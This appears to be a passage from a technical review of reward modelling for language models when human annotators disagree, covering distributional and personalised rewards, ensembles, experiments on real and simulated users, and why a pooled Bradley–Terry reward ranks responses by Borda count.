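so the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The plain and joking notes have the same mean, but their 1% quantiles are 1.84 and −1.65. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this quantile to make reward models less favourable to jailbroken responses, which may be helpful and harmful at once.

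With a bell curve, however, quantile scoring can also penalise a response because some annotators rate it highly. Suppose 80% of annotators give a response 3 and the rest give it 5. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so a bell curve fitted to these scores has a 1% quantile of 1.54. That is lower than the plain note's, although nobody gave the response less than 3. A categorical model with the right probabilities would give a 1% quantile of 3.

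A milder form of caution is to subtract a small multiple of the spread from the mean score. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 standard deviations, which gives roughly the 34% quantile if the scores follow a bell curve. Across their tests of choosing the best of several responses, this improved results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points over using the mean.

They got larger gains by letting the model abstain. For each pair, they estimated the probability that a score drawn from one response's distribution exceeds a score drawn from the other's, then set aside the pairs closest to 50%. Setting aside 30% of cases on the RMB benchmark raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points, for pairs and for longer lists of candidates. A developer with a single BT reward could also abstain when the margin is small, but the experiment doesn't compare the two approaches.

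### One annotator judges both responses

The mean-and-variance, categorical and ordinal models all draw the two responses' scores independently when they predict a vote, and Wang and colleagues do the same when they estimate which response would win. But one annotator judges both responses, and that person's two scores may be closely related. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory allows for this, because a single hidden variable determines both utilities, though their training losses do not.

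Suppose annotators score two drafts of the joking note, A and B. Half enjoy the joke and give A a 5 and B a 4. The other half dislike it and give A a 2 and B a 1, so everyone prefers A.

| Score for A | Score for B | Share of annotators | Share of independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |

A loses only in the third row, which combines one person's low score for A with another person's high score for B. The true score distributions therefore predict a 75% share for A when the real share is 100%. Normal distributions with the same means and variances predict a 68% share.

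A model trained on ratings would learn the correct spreads but mispredict the vote. If it were trained on votes instead, it could reach 100% only by moving the two distributions apart until they no longer overlap, which would make the distributions wrong.

Adding the plain note, C, makes matters worse. Everyone scores C at 3, so it splits the votes evenly with A and with B. Independent distributions can match all three vote shares only if C scores above both drafts half the time and below both the other half. For example, the model could fix A at 4 and B at 3 while splitting C between 5 and 1. Its predictions would then match every vote share, but C would look divisive even though it is the only note everyone agrees about. A cautious developer using the 1% quantile would choose A, which half the annotators dislike, over C. If the data also include a note that everyone scores 4.5, no set of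 independent distributions can fit all the votes.

For bell curves, the missing quantity is the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores across annotators. The variance of their difference should be

$$s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

and the standard loss sets $\rho$ to zero. With a correlation of 0.9, the predicted share for A over B rises from 68% to 93%. A correlation that is the same for every pair does little harm if the spreads are equal too, but one that differs between pairs can cause serious errors. Such differences are likely when a developer asks a chatbot for many drafts and picks one, because some drafts will share a joke, a tone or a format that annotators feel strongly about, and others won't.

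Independent draws are a reasonable model of momentary noise, such as a slip of attention that affects one score and not the other. They are a much worse model of lasting differences in taste, which distributional models are meant to capture. In the synthetic test above, one coin flip sets the utilities of both responses. When two responses above 0.8 are compared, the larger number always wins on one side of the coin and ties on the other. Counting a tie as half a win, its true share is 75%, but independent draws from the correct distributions predict 62.5%.

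A Gaussian model could avoid the problem by predicting a correlation for each pair. HelpSteer2 has data for this, because each annotator scored both responses in a pair. Models that apply one scorer to both responses avoid the problem by design. Fang and colleagues list two such families: ensembles, which combine several reward functions, and models that receive information about the annotator. In the joking-note example, one reward function could give A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 3, and another could give them 2, 1 and 3. Choosing one function at random and using it for the whole comparison reproduces every vote. Ratings would still be needed to show which note is divisive, because adding 2 to all of the second function's scores would make C look contested without changing any votes.

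## The case for several reward functions: groups, ensembles and individual users

Someone who laughs at one joking note will probably laugh at the next. On this view, annotators disagree because individuals, or groups who share a viewpoint, have different preferences, and each individual or group judges responses consistently. A model of disagreement should then contain several complete reward functions.

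The simplest version trains a separate reward on each annotator's comparisons, but most annotators supply too few. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between the bias of a pooled reward, which misrepresents people with unusual tastes, and the variance of a personal one. Suppose people repeatedly choose between a joking note and a plain one, and the votes split evenly overall. A developer could predict each person's next choices from that person's own record or from the overall share. With ten past choices per person, the personal record gives the lower squared error only if people's true shares vary with a standard deviation above 15 percentage points. With 225 past choices per person, that threshold falls to about 3 points. Practical designs reduce the noise by sharing most of the model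 between people.

### Personal weights on a shared model

Park and colleagues write the reward of user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y)=\theta_u^\top\psi(x,y)$$

The network $\psi$, trained on all users' comparisons, turns a prompt and response into a short list of features. The vector $\theta_u$ records how much user $u$ values each feature. For a new user, the developer freezes $\psi$ and fits only $\theta_u$.

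Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, restrict the personal part further. In one version of their method, each user's reward is a weighted average of $K$ prototype rewards:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,r_k(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1$$

At each training step, the developer takes a batch of comparisons labelled with annotator identities, mixes the prototypes using each annotator's current weights, and computes a loss on the resulting margins. The developer then updates the prototypes and weights together to reduce the loss. For a new user, the developer fits only $K$ weights, because the prototypes stay fixed after training.

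For example, one prototype might score a joking note 2 points higher than a plain one, and the other might score it 2 points lower. A user with weight $w$ on the first prototype and $1-w$ on the second has a margin of $4w-2$ for the joke. If that user picks the joke in eight of ten such pairs, the best-fitting weight is 0.85. No weight can raise the predicted share of joke choices above 88%, the first prototype's prediction, so the model can't represent users whose preferences are more extreme than the prototypes'.

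*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one user can penalise what another rewards. It also splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single reward, which makes it easy to measure what the personal part adds.

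Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the weights with a vector $z$ that a network infers from the user's past comparisons $D_u$. An encoder reads the comparisons and outputs a normal distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$. A decoder then scores each response given a draw of $z$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

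The first term is the usual BT log-likelihood, conditional on $z$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the inferred distributions close to a standard normal, which discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

The penalty can also cause VPL to collapse into a single pooled reward. If the decoder doesn't use $z$, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the same standard normal for every user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse at every penalty strength they tried on a dataset with four simulated types of user. They suggest that the decoder can already predict most choices from the text of the prompt and response, while the signal about the user is weak and noisy.

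To fix this, they invent an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every past comparison. An extra loss trains the encoder to reverse the sign of the mean of $z$ for this opposite user while keeping the variance the same. An encoder that gives everybody the same output can't satisfy that loss. A second network reshapes the normal distribution into more flexible forms, and the decoder learns to rely on $z$ more when $z$ carries a stronger signal.

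### Groups found by expectation–maximisation

A developer might instead assume that annotators belong to a few types, each with its own reward, without knowing who belongs to which. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between guessing the types and refitting the rewards. Let $\alpha_k$ be the share of annotators of type $k$, and let $m_{k,j}$ be the margin by which that type's reward favours the response an annotator chose in comparison $j$. The probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

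$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\alpha_k\prod_j\sigma(m_{k,j})}{\sum_l\alpha_l\prod_j\sigma(m_{l,j})}$$

where the products run over that annotator's comparisons. In the refitting step, each type's reward minimises the BT loss over all comparisons, with annotator $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$. The new $\alpha_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over annotators.

Suppose two equally common types of annotator choose joking notes 80% and 20% of the time. An annotator who picks the joke in three of four comparisons has a 94% probability of belonging to the first type. After a single comparison, the probability would be 80% at most. EM therefore requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about that person. The types must also start with different rewards. If they all start with the same one, EM calculates that every annotator is equally likely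 to belong to each type, and every refit produces the pooled reward again.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) adapts EM to DPO, so that refitting trains one policy per annotator type without a separate reward model. It also proves that pairwise choices are not always enough to identify the types, and gives a way to merge the policies into one that treats the types equitably.

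### Ensembles without identities

Halpern and colleagues do without annotator identities altogether. Their ensemble consists of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. Each function casts an all-or-nothing vote for the response it scores higher, so the predicted share for A is

$$\hat p(x,A,B)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big]$$

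The ensemble is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if the average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the true vote share and the average is over prompts and pairs of responses from a base model. If the true vote is 60–40 for A over B, an ensemble of five equally weighted functions, three favouring A and two favouring B, would have zero error. A single reward would have an error of at least 0.16 on this pair, because its vote must be 0 or 1, even if its BT probability is exactly 60%.

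Halpern and colleagues count votes this way because they want to train a separate policy on each reward function. When the KL penalty is weak, each policy almost always produces the response that its own reward favours. If a developer picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, the mixture's responses stay close to 60–40 on a pair that splits annotators 60–40, whereas a policy trained on the pooled reward would nearly always produce the response the majority prefers. The developer could also show answers from several policies or let users choose a policy.

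A small ensemble is enough in principle. Imagine drawing $k$ annotators at random and giving each one's true reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair with vote share $p$, the number of functions that favour A follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}$$

The same bound holds on average over all pairs. Since a random draw achieves it on average, at least one set of $k$ annotators must achieve it. An ensemble of $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon)\rceil$ functions is therefore enough for a squared error of $\varepsilon$. A typical error of 10 percentage points ($\varepsilon=0.01$) requires 25 functions and one of 5 points requires 100, however many annotators or responses there are. The proof doesn't show how to find these functions, because nobody observes the annotators' true rewards.

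Exact calibration is harder, even when the developer knows every vote share for a single prompt with $m$ responses. If some mixture of rankings produces these shares, then a mixture of at most $\binom m2+1$ rankings (46 for ten responses) also does. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such a mixture is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The difficulty is that many tables of vote shares can't come from any mixture of rankings. For example, 70% of people can't prefer A to B while 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each ranking satisfies at most two of these preferences, so the three shares can't total more than 200%, but these total 210%. The restrictions become much more complicated with more responses. An efficient method for finding calibrated ensembles could also efficiently test whether a table is possible. By a classic result in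 optimisation, that test could then be used to efficiently solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to order the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

A calibrated ensemble might contain some extreme reward functions. Another theorem limits their total weight, but the limit is loose at realistic levels of error. Even on the least divided of the four experimental datasets, where the average majority was 84%, the theorem allows an ensemble with $\varepsilon=0.01$ to give over half its weight to functions that disagree with a random annotator on three quarters of comparisons.

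In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward at a time:

1. Train a first reward model so that $\sigma$ of its margin matches the vote shares as closely as possible in squared error.
2. Compute the residual for each pair, which is the vote share minus the current ensemble's prediction.
3. Train another reward model from the same starting checkpoint, with the residual as its target.
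4. Add it to the ensemble, refit all the weights, and repeat from step 2 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

Suppose the first reward scores the majority's response higher on every pair. On a 60–40 pair the ensemble then predicts 100% for that response, so the residual is −0.4, or +0.4 if the responses appear in the opposite order. If both orders are equally common, the best value of $\sigma$ for the majority response in the second reward is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the majority's share. This is 10% for a 60–40 pair, 40% for a 90–10 pair and 50% for a unanimous one. The second reward therefore learns to score the minority's response higher wherever people disagree. This helps on close votes, but on a 90–10 pair even a slight preference counts as a full vote for the minority, and later rewards have to compensate.

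The ensembles, of eight rewards each, matched held-out vote shares better than any single all-or-nothing reward could. Their members also ranked new drafts differently, which Halpern and colleagues treat as evidence of distinct preference patterns. But the fitting procedure pushes each new member to disagree with the earlier ones, and it would do so even if a 60–40 vote came from five annotators who were each undecided. The members are coherent viewpoints in that each ranks all responses, but they need not correspond to any actual group of people.

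### Tests with simulated users

Personal rewards succeed most clearly where researchers designed the disagreement. The main language test in *PAL* uses summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that a majority of users always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. Ordinary DPO, trained without user identities, predicted 55% of new users' choices, while *PAL* reached 92% with ten labelled comparisons per new user. However, length decides every choice in this test, so in principle a single comparison reveals which group a user belongs to.

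Kim and Kim simulated users who each care about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and used GPT-4's scores for that quality to determine each user's choices. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model follow.

| Reward model | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled BT | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, no identities | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
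| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided model gained almost 5 points over the pooled reward with four types, but only about 1 with two. VPL did no better than the pooled reward even with two types, where its user vector had not collapsed, so a vector can vary between users without helping to predict their choices.

Some simulated users barely need personal rewards. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes five users whose preferences are defined by different weightings of ten existing reward models. A single reward predicted 92.4% of their choices on average, probably because each test pair compared a user's highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked. Two designs that combine several specialised rewards became less accurate after adapting to 50 comparisons from each user.

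### Tests with real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena and about 720 participants in PRISM, an international study of opinions about chatbot answers. The typical Chatbot Arena user supplied 7 comparisons, and the typical PRISM participant supplied 22. The researchers kept questions that seemed to leave room for personal taste and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This selection should favour personal rewards.

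With 8-billion-parameter models, the pooled reward predicted 68.3% of choices by Arena users and 64.3% by PRISM users, while VPL, PAL and a third personal method reached at most 56.7% and 58.2%. Adding a written description of each user to the pooled reward changed accuracy by less than the margin of error. The test slightly favoured the pooled reward, which was also trained on data that the filters had removed, including about 23,000 Arena comparisons. But a developer would have the same advantage in practice, since a pooled reward can learn from people who gave only one or two comparisons.

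Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran this benchmark in *P-GenRM* and added a different kind of personal reward. Their model reads a user's past comparisons, writes a description of the user's preferences and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, and scores the responses.

| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled BT | 67.2% | 63.3% |
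| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 scorings averaged | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM's gain over the pooled reward may not come from personalisation alone, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing before scoring and trained on examples from a stronger model. A variant that used only the preferences of eight similar users gives better evidence. Accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, so the user's own history seems to matter. That history may reveal the topics a person asks about as well as their tastes.

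Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation by comparing the same model with and without each user's deviation from the shared reward. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference study in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The shared reward was 3 points more accurate than the reward model they started from. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the variation between training runs. The 37 people with at least 250 comparisons showed no gain either. For 60 people not seen in training, adapting to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and adapting to as many as 50 was never more accurate than using the shared reward. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

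The method can detect personal tastes when they exist. Among 60 simulated users with strongly conflicting preferences, personal rewards were 91% accurate, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. The researchers also added an artificial preference signal to PRISM's numerical representations of responses, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. However, these representations came from a frozen reward model that scores a response the same way for every user, and it may have discarded details that distinguish people's tastes. The artificial signal can't test for this because the researchers added it after any such loss. Eldagla and colleagues therefore do not rule out preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

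They also report that a preprocessing bug affected the higher accuracies published for LoRe, an earlier method that gives each user personal weights over a shared set of reward functions. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones, which was worse than the reward model it started from.

A personal reward can also use a person's history without learning what the person likes. Some models receive past comparisons as part of the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reversed the labels in these comparisons and found that 86% of initially correct predictions stayed the same. Removing the history lowered accuracy on the training data from 97% to 48% in one case, so the models were using it, perhaps through cues such as which questions the user had asked. Some insensitivity to reversed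 labels could be reasonable, because few real people prefer the worse answer every time. Still, in tests that again used simulated users, a method that writes each comparison's direction into the model's weights was up to 5.85 points more accurate than other approaches.

### When several rewards reduce to one

If every user has the same weights, PAL's weighted average is a single BT reward. The same happens when VPL's reward does not depend on its user vector, when the personal deviations are zero, or when all the types in an EM model share a reward. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that personalisation becomes less valuable as the dialogue becomes more informative. If someone asks for a funny note, the prompt already shows what they want, so the pooled reward can favour a joke without a user vector.

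Several rewards also reduce to their average when the chatbot has no information about its user and the goal is to maximise average reward. PAL gives a new user the average of existing users' rewards until that user's first labels arrive. Shirali and colleagues suggest learning a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling a set of comparisons with the average, so that a developer can run ordinary DPO on the new labels.

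Learning the rewards separately may still be worthwhile in that case, because their average can differ from the pooled reward, as it did in the tone example. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble doesn't directly provide such an average, because its calibration depends only on how each member ranks responses. Multiplying one member's rewards by ten would leave every predicted vote unchanged but could reverse how the average reward ranks two responses.

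## How much of the disagreement is real difference in preference?

Personal and group rewards are worth learning only if a person's preferences last from one judgement to the next. A 60–40 vote on the wedding notes might come from two lasting tastes, but it might also come from annotators who pictured different colleagues or who skimmed the notes.

### How often annotators split

Halpern and colleagues report the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in three datasets of human judgements. In small panels, this share is well above half even when everyone guesses, because chance alone usually makes one side larger. If four people each flip a coin, they split 2–2 with probability 6/16, 3–1 with probability 8/16 and 4–0 with probability 2/16, so the majority share averages 69%.

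| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 | 84% | 64–66% |

The MultiPref figure of 63% is lower than random guessing would produce, which suggests a quirk in how ties were counted. Halpern and colleagues say that they exclude ties, yet they list 25% among the possible majority shares. With four annotators, the leading response can have 25% only if ties stay in the total, as when one person prefers A and three call it a tie. Two votes for A and two ties would then count as a 50% share, although nobody preferred B. The 63% therefore probably understates agreement among people who picked a side. HelpSteer2's 74% may have the same problem, because its annotators rated each response separately and could give both the same rating.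 The Reddit summaries are clearly less divisive. The last column assumes seven or eight annotators for every pair, but even if some pairs had fewer, coin flips by two or more people would never average above 75%.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was low but above chance, with a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

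Even chance-level agreement would not prove that anybody was guessing, since two equal camps with opposite tastes would produce it too.

### What contested pairs have in common

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each and agreed moderately well on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. One pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

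| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
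| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Style is the largest class of disagreement, since length alone plays a part in about two fifths of contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

The table supports a weaker conclusion.

The labels describe how the responses differ, but nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The researchers labelled only contested pairs, and chatbot answers often differ in length and format even when everyone prefers the same one, so these differences may not explain the disagreement. Disagreements over mistakes in a response are also hard to classify, because an annotator who misses a false statement has made an error, while one who notices it and considers it minor has different priorities.

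Annotators' explanations might not show whether they disagree because their preferences differ. *Worth the Wait* (2026) compared chatbot answers written out on screen with stored answers that appeared at once. The stored answers won only 22% of 474 decisive votes, and differences between the texts did not account for this. Voters nevertheless called the stored answers incomplete, superficial or incorrect. If some annotators see a fast answer and others a slow one, the delay becomes hidden context that splits the vote without any difference in values.

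### Do people agree with themselves?

Asking the same person twice helps to separate wavering from lasting differences. Let $q$ be one annotator's probability of choosing A, and let $p$ be the average of $q$ over annotators. If repeated answers are independent, one person gives the same answer twice with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Averaged over annotators, the gap is

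$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]-\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

If every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing A over B each time they are asked, two annotators agree 52% of the time, and an annotator asked twice gives the same answer 52% of the time. If instead 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B, two annotators still agree 52% of the time, but an annotator asked twice always gives the same answer.

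Direct evidence on chatbot responses is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, people who choose their favourite four times in five would agree with themselves 68% of the time. The margin of error on the observed 68% is at least 11 percentage points. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't compare self-agreement with agreement between people.

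Other kinds of judgement are more stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated moral scenarios to 52 people, most of whom gave the same answer over 90% of the time. But on the controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, so the same split can reflect both firm opinions and near-random answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people disagreed considerably about how similar two responses were, but each person's ratings stayed stable when they later saw a pair again in reverse order. Those lasting differences might come more from how people interpret "similar" than from their values.

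Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Position* that many recorded judgements are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. One participant in PRISM, the international study of chatbot answers, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by one person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

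Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 exact repeats with gaps that large. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions constructed on the spot, four to failures of the rating process, and one to a real but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases because the scores changed, so the counts can't be used to estimate how many ratings in general lack an opinion behind them. A score can also change when the preference doesn't. For example, someone who marks every response 20 points lower on another day still ranks them the same way.

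Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results rather than averaging out. But the filter may also remove a real point of view, since the people it drops tend to be more tolerant. People who rate almost everything near 100 also have little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

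### Choosing between two acceptable responses

Some splits may arise only because annotators have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. They give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. People who accept both dates would appear to disagree if they had to choose one and chose differently.

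The 79% mainly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown a similar result. The study is therefore weak evidence of shared support for particular responses, but it shows that a losing response is often good enough. On such prompts, a pooled reward that favours either response would leave most annotators with something they accept.

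### Matching the remedy to the cause

If annotators disagree because of labelling errors, the natural remedy is to keep one reward and give less weight to unreliable annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, are noise. But annotators followed two different instructions, so some labels counted as noise may be correct under the instruction the annotator was following.

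Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build on the model in which annotators share one reward $r$ and differ only in their reliability $\beta$. They estimate $\beta$ as a weighted sum of an annotator's traits, such as age and familiarity with chatbots. Doubling $\beta$ and halving $r$ would leave every prediction unchanged, so they fix one trait's weight at 1. They train by alternating small updates to $r$ and $\beta$, holding one fixed while updating the other. On 42,306 PRISM comparisons, estimated reliability was 0.20 higher than the baseline group's for people somewhat familiar with language models, 0.28 higher for people aged 55–64, and only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English.

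An unusual taste can look like poor judgement in this model. Suppose young annotators prefer short responses as strongly as everyone else prefers long ones. The model can fit their votes perfectly by giving the young annotators a reliability of −1, which Liu, Lu and Sun would interpret as inexpert or even adversarial behaviour. Traits may also be poor predictors of carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Even a correct reliability model mostly changes the size of the margins, because differences in noisiness alone usually don't change the ranking.

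Disagreement caused by ambiguous requests needs a different fix, because a model with two rewards would treat two readings of a request as two sets of preferences. Clearer prompts remove the ambiguity during data collection. In use, the chatbot can ask what the user means or cover several readings, as response B does in the wedding example. Current evaluation methods may discourage clarifying questions, though. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.9.

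The labelling criterion can be ambiguous too. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clarifying the instructions in such cases and keeping personalised or distributional rewards for real differences in values.

Lasting differences that carry over to new prompts justify those richer rewards. Personal rewards did not improve predictions for participants in Community Alignment, which suggests that differences between annotators may often be too small, or too specific to one prompt, for current models to learn.

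### Data that would separate the causes

No single test distinguishes all the causes of disagreement. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will label repeated comparisons consistently, so a developer also needs to check how disagreement changes when the instructions are clearer.

| Cause of the split | Same person, same pair, days later | Same person, similar pairs | After clarifying the request or criterion |
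|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or no opinion | Answers often change | No stable pattern | Split remains |
| Ambiguous request or criterion | Answers may repeat | Choices follow the person's reading | Split shrinks |
| Lasting taste or values | Answers mostly repeat | The same taste recurs | Split remains |

Existing data could support the test in the middle column. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled an average of 225 pairs each, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators averaged 75. A researcher could check whether annotators who favour shorter responses in one half of their pairs also do so in the other half.

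The repeat test needs new labels, because people rarely judge the same response twice in most widely used datasets. If self-agreement is near 68%, about 330 repeated comparisons spread over many people would measure it to within 5 percentage points. That is less than 1% of the roughly 40,000 judgements in MultiPref.

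## Does the pooled reward rank responses as the average annotator would?

When annotators have lasting differences in taste, a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their votes ranks responses by how often they win comparisons. This ranking matches the ranking by average reward under the conditions set out earlier, such as independent deviations from the average. Without those conditions, a response that most people slightly prefer can outrank one that a minority badly needs.

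### Why the ranking is the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by Borda count, the chance that a response beats another drawn at random from the comparison data.

Take one prompt, with every pair of responses equally common and unlimited votes. Let $r(a)$ be the pooled reward of response $a$, and let $p_{ac}$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $c$. Setting the derivative of the BT loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives the condition mentioned earlier, that predicted wins equal actual wins:

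$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p_{ac}$$

Now define a function that gives the predicted wins for any reward $t$:

$$S(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma\big(t-r(c)\big)$$

This sum includes $a$ itself, which contributes $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ when $t=r(a)$, so $S(r(a))$ equals the actual wins of $a$ plus one half. $S$ is the same function for every response and increases with $t$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. A small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite when votes are unanimous, adds another increasing term to $S$, so the conclusion still holds.

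The theorem assumes that the model can assign any reward to each response, which a neural network with shared parameters can only approximate. The theorem also determines only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. Shirali and colleagues apply the same argument to DPO, using the policy's log-ratios to the reference model in place of the rewards, and they know of no general formula for the size of the gaps.

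### Why strong preferences count for too little

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers would rather see other content, so RLHF teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, which disadvantages the students who need it.

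Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of reward when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10. Mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2 but loses the vote 80–20, so the pooled reward is lower by $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) for the answer that mentions it. If the low-income students gained 100 instead, mentioning the grant would raise the average by 19.2, but everyone would vote the same way. Least-squares regression on everyone's ratings would avoid this problem because it learns the average.

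Siththaranjan and colleagues show exactly how the Borda count loses this information. With $u(a,z)$ again for the utility of response $a$ given hidden context $z$, let $F_z(t)$ be the fraction of all responses that an annotator with that context values below $t$, with ties counting half. Then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \bar u(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

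The Borda count is thus an average of percentiles. If an annotator prefers a response to 90% of the others, its percentile is about 90 whether the annotator finds it slightly better or much better than them. When an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, $F_z$ is S-shaped, so it exaggerates differences between middling responses and shrinks those between extreme ones.

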